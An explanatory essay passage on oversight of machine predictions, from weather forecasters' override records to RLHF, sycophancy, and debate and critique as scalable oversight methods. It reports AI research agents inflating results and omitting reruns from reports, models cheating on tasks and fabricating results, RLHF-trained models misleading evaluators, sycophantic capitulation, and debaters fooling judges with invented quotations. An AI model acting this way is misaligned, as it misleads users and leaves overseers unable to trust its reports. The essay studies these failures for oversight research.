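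Automation bias can lead experts to accept predictions they should override. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced readers classified about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%. Experience helped, but even the experts accepted many wrong suggestions on images they could read for themselves.

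People can also follow a machine without trusting it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared judges' bail decisions with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation can change the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime.

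If blame is part of the problem, more public attention may not help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before they faced re-election, then went back to normal. Misconduct hardly changed, so scrutiny had made the judges follow the algorithm more often without making them better at using it.

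A more promising remedy for automation bias is to have forecasters write down their own number, with reasons, before they open the guidance. That way the machine's answer can't influence their number, and any disagreement is on record. An office can also include faulty guidance in training exercises to see who notices the errors.

Measures against automation bias can easily make aversion more common, and vice versa. A forecaster who has just had a lesson on model faults will catch more bad guidance but also reject more good guidance. An office that counts only bad overrides will therefore gradually move towards automation bias, while one that counts only the model faults its staff missed will move towards aversion.

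### Partial adjustment and continuity

A forecaster who thinks 41 and sees 46 may want to publish something in between. For two forecasts with independent errors and no consistent bias, the weight on the forecaster's figure that gives the smallest average squared error is

weight = m² / (m² + f²)

where m is the typical size of the model's errors and f that of the forecaster's (the square root of the average squared error in each case). If the model typically misses by 2 °C and the forecaster by 4 °C, the weight is 4 / (4 + 16), or 20%, and the office should publish 45. Splitting the difference at 43.5 looks like the modest choice, but it would give a typical error of about 2.2 °C, slightly worse than using the model alone.

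Even 20% is too much if forecaster and model tend to be wrong together. With a correlation r between their errors, the formula becomes

weight = (m² − r × m × f) / (m² + f² − 2 × r × m × f)

At a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 4 − 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 0, so the forecaster's opinion deserves no weight because it adds nothing to the model's. The radiologists missed this when they treated their own reading and the AI's as independent evidence. A broken-leg cue is valuable because it provides information the model lacks, and a forecaster who has one should adjust the model's prediction by the cue's estimated effect instead of averaging. A vague compromise also introduces an avoidable error when the model is right. If Saturday reaches 46 degrees, as the model predicted, a published forecast of 43 is off by three degrees.

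Forecasters also make partial adjustments, spread over several forecasts, because they want continuity, as happened with Hurricane Joaquin. Michael Brennan, the hurricane centre's director, told Meszaros that continuity is one of the main things a human forecaster provides.

Suppose the guidance for Saturday jumps from 40 to 46 °C, and the office publishes twice a day, each time moving its forecast halfway to the latest guidance. If the jump was a fluke and the next run is back at 40, the public has seen 43 instead of 46, and the caution was worthwhile. If the guidance stays at 46, the office publishes 43, then 44.5, then 45.25. A hospital that calls in extra staff at 45 then calls them a day later than it would have if the office had published 46 immediately.

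An office can use its past revisions to check whether it responds too slowly or too strongly to new evidence. If upward changes to the official forecast are usually followed by more upward changes, the office is responding too slowly, because a forecaster who already expects to raise Saturday's number tomorrow should raise it today. If upward changes are usually followed by reversals, the office is overreacting to noise.

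Forecasters can keep their forecasts steady without losing accuracy when the models are erratic, but they lose more accuracy by lagging behind a model as it improves. Four and five days ahead, official Atlantic track forecasts from 2023 to 2025 were more accurate and more consistent than those of the GFS, the European model, the British model and HCCA. That comparison did not include DeepMind's model, whose 2026 lead over the official forecast was greatest at those ranges, according to WPLG Local 10.

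### Keeping a record of overrides

Forecasters remember the overrides that worked, so an office that wants to know which objections justify an override has to record objections before the outcome is known. The invented entry below changes the Saturday example so that the forecaster knows about smoke.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Written | Wednesday, 3 p.m., before publication |
| Guidance for Saturday | 46 °C |
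| Official forecast | 43 °C |
| Fact | A large fire is burning upwind, and the air-quality forecast has thick smoke over the town from Saturday morning |
| Evidence that the model lacks it | The guidance has no smoke input and predicts full sunshine |
| Predicted effect | 3 °C cooler, from 12 earlier smoky days on which the guidance was 2 to 4 °C too high |
| Withdraw the override if | The air-quality forecast moves the smoke away from the town by Friday noon |
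| What happened | Thick smoke from 10 a.m., high of 44 °C |
| Score | Guidance missed by 2 °C, official forecast by 1 °C |
| Reviewer's comment | Right reason, effect overestimated by 1 °C |

The record shows whether the forecaster's reason was right, as well as whether the temperature was. If the smoke had not arrived and an unexpected sea breeze had held the town to 43 °C, the official forecast would have been perfect but the objection would have been wrong. A reviewer who saw only the temperatures would have encouraged the forecaster to make the same kind of override again.

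After two summers the office might have 60 entries, again invented here.

| Reason for the override | Number | Guidance's average error | Official forecast's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from the model, such as smoke | 15 | 3.1 °C | **2.0 °C** |
| Known fault in the blend's correction | 10 | 2.8 °C | **1.9 °C** |
| Forecast looked too extreme | 35 | **2.2 °C** | 2.9 °C |

Over all 60 cases both averages are 2.5 °C, so overriding appears to make no difference until the cases are sorted by reason. The sorted record supports letting forecasters override freely when the machine lacks a fact or has a known fault, and requiring a second forecaster's agreement before anyone lowers a number because it looks extreme. The office should also separate overrides towards normal weather from those away from it, since forecasters are likely to be biased towards familiar weather, as the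 planners were towards optimism.

Reviewers should be slower to judge individuals, because someone who guessed at every override would still improve at least 13 forecasts out of 20 about 13% of the time. The judges in the bail study averaged roughly 600 cases and 110 overrides each, and Angelova and colleagues still found most estimates of individual judges' skill too imprecise to be reliable. Reviewers can get an answer sooner by pooling the whole staff's entries by type of reason.

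This kind of record works well for weather forecasts because forecasters can observe Saturday's temperature whatever the office predicted. But a manager who rejects an applicant the test rated green usually never learns how that person would have done. A firm could find out by letting the test decide in a small random share of the cases where a manager wants to overrule it. A court could hardly experiment with people's liberty like that, so the bail researchers had to rely on the near-random assignment of judges.

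Narrowing discretion also carries a risk. Novak and colleagues report the meteorologist Lance Bosart's worry that forecasters may lose the skill of recognising when to depart from the guidance as more of their work becomes automatic. An office that removes the power to override can still ask its forecasters to log the number they would have published and why. Keeping the log gives them practice, and if their numbers start to beat the guidance, the office will have the evidence it needs to restore that power.

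## What changes when a model is trained on human approval

AI weather models learn from past weather, while chatbots and other AI assistants learn partly from what human raters approve. Training weather models on forecasters' approval in the same way would have penalised correct predictions of the temperatures in June 2021.

### Why the plausibility check stops working

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. An expert who can't verify the answers accepts the ones that look plausible, which are 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The expert accepts 56 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, so 86% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 70% of all the answers. However, 14 of the 35 rejected answers, or 40%, were correct.

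Developers then train the system on the expert's approval. Suppose it gets no better at answering the questions, but 80% of its wrong answers now look plausible too.

| Invented example, 100 answers | Before training on approval | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 70 |
| Answers the expert accepts | 65 | 80 |
| **Share of accepted answers that are correct** | **86%** | **70%** |
| Share of rejected answers that are correct | 40% | 70% |

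The expert could now do equally well by accepting answers at random. In the terms used earlier for forecasts, the likelihood ratio of a plausible look has fallen from 80 / 30, or about 2.7, to 1. But a developer who measures only approval will see it rise from 65% to 80% and conclude that the system has improved.

Weather models also produce believable wrong forecasts, as they did for Hurricane Otis, but nobody trained them to make their errors believable. An office that has measured how often believable forecasts fail can therefore keep using that rate until the model changes. Training an assistant on human approval can change how often its believable answers are wrong, so a test of how well raters spot errors before training may be a poor guide to how well they will spot them afterwards.

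The example is pessimistic in one respect, because raters do reject many wrong answers, so training on their approval can also make a system more accurate. If training raised the number of correct answers to 80, and 80% of both correct and wrong answers looked plausible, the expert would accept 64 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. Both numbers are higher than before, and the number of wrong answers accepted has nearly doubled. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

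Training on approval also discourages correct answers that look wrong. The system may learn to explain them better, which is useful, but it may also learn to replace them with familiar wrong answers that the expert would approve of.

### Wrong answers that evaluators accepted

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in people. In one task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, read a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with the model's argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which of two possible answers was right. In the other task, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

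For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar answers, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in a larger set. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

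| Change after RLHF | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that evaluators approved | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| **Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted** | **41.0% to 65.1%** | **46.7% to 70.2%** | **29.6% to 47.9%** |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the specific reward, the evaluators' judgments ended up less accurate than chance.

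Wrong outputs were harder for evaluators to catch after RLHF. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the questions both times and spending slightly longer on the programs after RLHF. Before RLHF, the model's argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented statistics more convincing. Its programs were also harder to read, so the students evaluating them relied more on their own tests. In one case, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The later model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator wrote.

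Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

The models were small by today's standards, with about 7 billion parameters each, and the evaluators had only minutes. An expert with a week and access to the sources might have caught most of the errors. But developers often collect feedback from short, unaided judgements, so the time limits were reasonable.

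A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a similar pattern in the wording of answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase over the starting model. In a test set about products for sale, all four kinds of misleading language the study tracked became substantially more frequent. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 10% and empty rhetoric by about 6%, while unverified claims and statements that mislead by omission rose by about 4%.

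### Agreeing with the user

An easy way for an assistant to win approval is to agree with the user, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were very unsure of it, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

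Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic to find out whether raters had encouraged sycophancy. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers. Selecting answers with the reward model behind Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

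Even a modest preference can have a large effect, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes how often a model gives each answer according to the formula

new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(β × reward)

where β is how strongly the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees in 40% of its answers and corrects the user in 60%. Raters slightly prefer agreement, so the reward model gives agreeing answers 1 and corrections 0.5. With β at 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7, and the model agrees 64% of the time. With β at 4, it agrees 83% of the time. The raters' preference is the same in both cases.

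If the model had agreed only 1% of the time at first, a β of 2 would raise that to just under 3%. A model that is already sure of the facts is therefore fairly safe from this effect. But when β is high, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones, even if corrections earn more on average. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that the gap in reward between agreement and correction predicted which way the model's behaviour would move.

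Training on approval can't explain all sycophancy, though. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers usually train it next to imitate example answers, and then on preferences. Even the base models shifted towards a claim in the question, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger.

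When a user objected to a correct answer without offering a reason or an alternative, the base models mostly kept their answer. Every version with further training gave in more often than its base model. The finished models dropped more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. The increase began at the imitation stage, before any training on preferences. Preference training then reduced the tendency to give in among the Tülu 3 models, while in the OLMo 2 models it kept growing.

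The main tests used multiple-choice questions and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, so the percentages may not apply to the best current assistants. The results still give reason for caution about the common practice of checking an answer by asking "Are you sure?" An overseer learns something from that question only if the model drops wrong answers more often than right ones.

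These measurements also leave out how users perceive the answers. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies this gap in its review of the research. A model that changes its answer under pressure may mislead one user and make another suspicious. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is more informative here because it recorded what people believed.

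### Research reports that look better than the research

AI agents now write whole research papers, which are much harder to judge than multiple-choice answers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with a method people had recently published, which neither model had seen.

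Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both models reported inflated results because they had rerun nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance variation. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the average by chance alone. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol omitted its own reruns from its report.

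Both reports also described their methods in detail and presented them as new and useful. Few statements were plainly false, so a reader would have had to examine the experiments to discover that the methods did little or already existed. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training, and did not mention where the idea came from.

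Owen and Bye say the reruns were probably *reward hacking*, where a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They don't attribute this to training on human approval, and they say it is unclear how far the models were cheating intentionally, confused or just incoherent. The agents had a numerical target to beat, which could have encouraged this behaviour without any human rater.

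In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found weak research without this kind of deception. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their more impressive claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Still, one paper's conclusion that no method of that kind could work rested on a few failed attempts, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

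These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and they found the papers unconvincing. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports, even though every other reviewer was much more negative.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that the Stanford tool can't be trusted on its own, and reports that reviewers who could see a project's underlying files as well as the paper found three kinds of failure. In a larger test, described in EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, and none met all the criteria scientists had set. An overseer should therefore ask for the code, the data and a list of every run before judging whether a paper is convincing.

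### Rewarding outcomes that people can check

The most direct remedy is to train assistants more like weather models, on whether their answers are right. Wen and colleagues also tried this, rewarding the assistant for answering questions correctly and for writing programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, and the evaluators' tendency to accept wrong outputs grew much less than it had when the assistant was trained on imitated human judgement. For programs, the evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether the output was correct.

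On the questions, evaluators often marked themselves as unsure, because the model was rewarded only for its final answer and didn't learn to explain itself well. An overseer would have a more accurate model but less reason to believe any particular answer, like a forecaster using DeepMind's hurricane model. The overseer would need a scored record of the model's past answers to decide whether to defer.

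Rewarding outcomes removes the raters' tastes from the target, but the system then learns to pass whatever check measures the outcome, which can go badly when the check is narrow. In the program experiment, the model was rewarded for an objective outcome, passing two simple tests, and no rater scored the programs during training. The model learned to pass the tests, but its programs still misled the evaluators.

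Longer tasks give agents more ways to pass without doing the work. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledged in its documentation that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

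The check can also be faulty without anyone noticing. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a test of airline customer-service agents in which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on tasks involving the airline's database. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so the system graded only about half of its attempts and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded those too, under the test's own rules, the gap disappeared. If developers had trained an agent on that score, they would have taught it to end conversations in a way that triggered the grader. Liu recommends publishing the share of attempts that were actually graded, which would have exposed the fault.

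For the legal strategy or research plan, developers may have to wait years for an outcome they can reward, so they still depend on someone's judgement.

### Giving raters more information

Better-informed raters catch more errors, so wrong answers earn less reward. Developers can give raters more time, the underlying files, or help from other AI systems, such as through debate. Clearer instructions can also help. When Sharma and colleagues rewrote the input to Claude 2's reward model so that the user explicitly asked for the truth, it selected more truthful answers.

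*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI systems find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The best systems found about 30% of the errors eighteen months earlier, about 83% by February 2026 and 99% by July. The 99% figure comes from a set of single errors, of kinds that the researchers had listed in advance. It also doesn't show how often the systems object to sound work, which matters because a system that objected to everything would find every error.

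A checker that catches 99% of wrong papers can still be too weak when a system has many attempts. If an agent produces 100 wrong papers and the checker has an independent 1% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Training on the checker's verdicts has a similar effect, because it rewards whichever errors the checker misses. Developers can slow this down by using a second checker only to audit the results, not for training. They should also count the rejected drafts as well as the accepted one.

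Making raters more sceptical without giving them a way to check citations may lead a model to fabricate more evidence. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes tests in which models were rewarded only for changing a listener's belief. In one set of tests with stubborn listeners, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 steps of training. The model used false information at a rate of 0.73 after training against neutral listeners, compared with nearly 1.0 after training against stubborn ones. The listeners' resistance encouraged the model to invent more evidence because the reward didn't depend on whether the evidence was real.

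### Penalising claims that go too far

Developers can also subtract from the reward when an answer agrees too readily or claims too much. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example above, where agreeing answers earned 1 and corrections 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 on agreement would make the two rewards equal. The model would still agree with the false belief 40% of the time, as it did before training, because the penalty only prevents an increase. Developers also have to know which beliefs are false, because penalising agreement with users who are right would teach the model to contradict people.

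One way to penalize overconfidence is to ask the model for a probability and grade it with the Brier score, where lower is better. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average score of 0.21 if it reports 70% confidence, 0.27 if it reports 95%, and 0.25 if it reports 50%, so either overstating or understating confidence worsens the score. This works only where someone eventually learns the answer. Elsewhere, a rater has to judge whether a claim goes too far, and a model can learn to satisfy that rater with cautious wording.

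The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied show what this might look like, although nobody trained them on such a penalty during the experiment. When automated reviewers criticised the substance of their work, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of running better experiments. A penalty for overclaiming would rarely have applied to the resulting paper, but David Africa, one of the original authors, found it "dense and heavily hedged" and noted that its hypotheses became less interesting as the agent discarded each one.

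Developers would therefore also have to penalise a report for leaving out findings it should have included. The hurricane centre does something similar when it scores forecasts of rapid intensification, because it can count the storms that a forecaster missed. To count the findings missing from a research paper, a reviewer would need to know roughly what good work on the question could have found, as the researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers did.

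## Oversight methods for answers that cannot be scored

An overseer who receives a legal strategy or a research plan from an AI system has to judge it when it arrives, often with less knowledge of the subject than the system has. Researchers have proposed several methods to help and have mostly tested them on questions with known answers, so that they could score the overseers' judgments.

A good method should help the judge reject wrong answers more often than right ones, however convincing the answers look. It should also make the judge more accurate than someone who accepts everything the model says. The clinicians who could see a decision rule's answers did better than they did on their own but worse than the rule, so showing them the answers did not meet the second requirement.

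### People reviewing a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that an AI model was usually but not always right, then asked them to work out when to believe it. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

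Participants first gave their own answer and a probability. They then questioned the model freely, without using the internet, and answered again. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each option.

| First study | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People afterwards, without the two arguments | 69% |
| People afterwards, with the two arguments | 73% |
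| **Model alone** | **75%** |

Across both groups, people scored 71% after talking to the model, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying it every time. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) in which the model was wrong. Their overall score implies that they also answered correctly in about 82% of the cases in which it was right. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, they lost more by rejecting its correct answers than they gained by correcting its errors.

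These two rates show when reviewing is worthwhile. If the model is right with probability a, reviewing beats deferring only when

0.38 × (1 − a) > 0.18 × a

which holds when a is below about 68%. If the model were right 95% of the time and people rescued and spoiled answers at the same rates, reviewing would lower accuracy to about 80%.

Even the 38% overstates how well the questioning worked. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 12 others, people learned nothing useful, entered the wrong option by mistake, already knew the answer or broke the rules. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them.

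Reading arguments for both options made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer. It also made them more accurate when that answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. It did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and it made people's probability estimates slightly worse, because the model was right three times in four and trusting it usually helped.

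#### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

People in the first study spent only about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions in similar fields and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They first saw a written answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

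The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and as a group they also scored 73%. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, but two others scored 50% and 58%.

After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. The same happened when the researchers paid a $15 bonus for most correct answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

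A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and confirming each one may make the whole answer seem more reliable. In one Lojban question, the two translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral differed in a single word, so confirming that GPT-4 had translated "at the funeral" correctly couldn't help anyone choose between them. In this case, the list of research questions directed people to the word that mattered, but experts thought that only about 40% of the questions on the lists were likely to help.

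### Why an earlier experiment looked better

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot answered questions more accurately than people or the chatbot alone. On exam questions from many subjects, people and the chatbot each scored 57% alone and 75% together. On questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed, people scored 49%, the chatbot 59%, and the two together 77%. More elaborate prompting raised the chatbot's scores to 66% and 67% respectively, still about ten points below the scores people and the chatbot achieved together.

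Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the exam questions, people were less likely to be right when they had sent the model more than one message. They averaged 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and the difference was larger in a second set of data. This suggests that people may have done well by simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

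Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model gets 60% of the others right. If the person answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest, 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 76%, of the answers will be right, even if the person detects no errors in the model's reasoning. The gain comes from the person and the model knowing different things, so it would disappear with a later model that knew everything the person did.

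People probably talked with the model longer when a question was harder, so the longer conversations may not have caused the errors. On the story questions, the length of the conversation made no difference. People could ask the model for a quotation and search the story for it, which gave them evidence that did not depend on how convincing the model sounded.

### Debate

People may find errors more easily if another AI system has a reason to point them out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, which usually works like this in experiments:

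1. Researchers choose a question with two possible answers and assign each answer to a copy of a strong AI model.
2. Both copies write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. Each reads the other's argument and replies, typically for three rounds in all.
4. A person or a weaker model reads the transcript and picks an answer.

When developers use debate for training, they reward the copy of the model whose answer the judge picks. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to expose. For example, one copy might say that clause 12 of a long contract allows a client to withdraw, and the other might reply that clause 14 cancels clause 12. The judge can settle that point by reading two clauses instead of the whole contract.

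Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both on questions about stories. Only the debaters and consultants could read the story, but software marked which quotations were genuine.

| Accuracy on story questions | AI judges | Human judges |
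|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| **Debate** | **76%** | **88%** |

When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, where only one side argues. This supports the idea that the side defending the correct answer has an advantage when both sides argue well. But debate may have helped largely because it showed judges passages from a story they had never seen.

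*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes tests of debate on mathematics, coding, logic and science tasks in which the judge, a weaker AI model, had the same information as the debaters. On those tasks, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

Debate still beat consultancy, but consultancy is easy to beat because researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepts its advice is right only 50% of the time. Real assistants choose their own answers and are usually right more often. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose, judges were as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. When the same kind of model had to face an opponent, judges caught many more of its wrong choices and accepted slightly fewer of its right ones. As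 in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, whether this is better overall depends on how often the model is wrong. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had helped human judges beat this fairer form of consultancy with a modern frontier model.

#### Judges who start with a false belief

Two later experiments tested whether debate can change the minds of people who are already mistaken. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on factual claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

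*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects. About half of the participants began with a false belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. People in the debate group chose between two more specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, while accuracy in the consultancy group went from 51% to 49%. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may just be a return to that level, but it still finished nine points above the consultancy group.

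Combining people's judgements helped. When Carro and colleagues pooled individual answers by a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy further. Confidence also helped predict accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% were that confident.

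These people would have done far better by asking a model and accepting its answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 got about 85% of the same questions right without any debate. Carro and colleagues were testing whether debate could correct false beliefs, so they had reason to choose subjects with known answers, and the comparison could differ on questions the models also get wrong. Still, raising people's accuracy from 41% to 58% is not a reason to prefer their judgement to a source that is right 85% of the time.

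Replacing human judges with AI judges did not reliably help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Developers who plan to use a weak model as a judge therefore need to test that model.

#### Using debate to train a model

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. In the debate version, one copy of the model, called Alice, wrote a solution and another, called Bob, criticised it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to Alice, Alice earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25.

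Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text made to look like it came from the judge or a critic. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| **Weak judge, with critic** | **74.7%** |
| Correct answers used as the reward | 77.3% |

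The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points, but accuracy then stayed near the peak instead of falling. This stability matters more in practice, because developers who lack the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy begins to drop, so they cannot stop training at that point.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials the judge favoured length, so Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the weaker judge, though both sides resorted to capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach models to fool the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

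#### Honest debaters can still choose what to show

Even if both debaters are honest and the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater may influence what the judge believes about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many sets of true claims can support the same verdict. A debater can choose which claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them. In a debate about whether a research plan is feasible, for example, a debater that favoured one equipment supplier could win with true claims that all make that supplier look good.

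Holland and colleagues mathematically analyze a debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any of them. The judge upholds a challenge only if the report is off by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a debater could report 50.5% or 49.5% whenever the true probability was 50%, and lose no challenges. Each shift conveys almost no information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An added check for small errors that persist over several rounds limits this particular strategy.

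The calculation measures how much hidden information a transcript can carry, but nobody has yet tested how far that information would sway human judges. The result is a reason to check both whether the verdict was right and what else the judge has come to believe after a debate.

### AI-written critiques

A single critique may give a judge most of the benefit of a debate. One model answers, a second looks for flaws, and the judge reads the answer and the critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in earlier studies such critiques helped people find errors in summaries and code, but the critics sometimes invented errors.

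Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote the answer and also acted as an independent critic that could agree or disagree with that answer, and the weaker model judged. In three of the pairs, the judges were clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they heard from the critic as well as the model defending its answer. They accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

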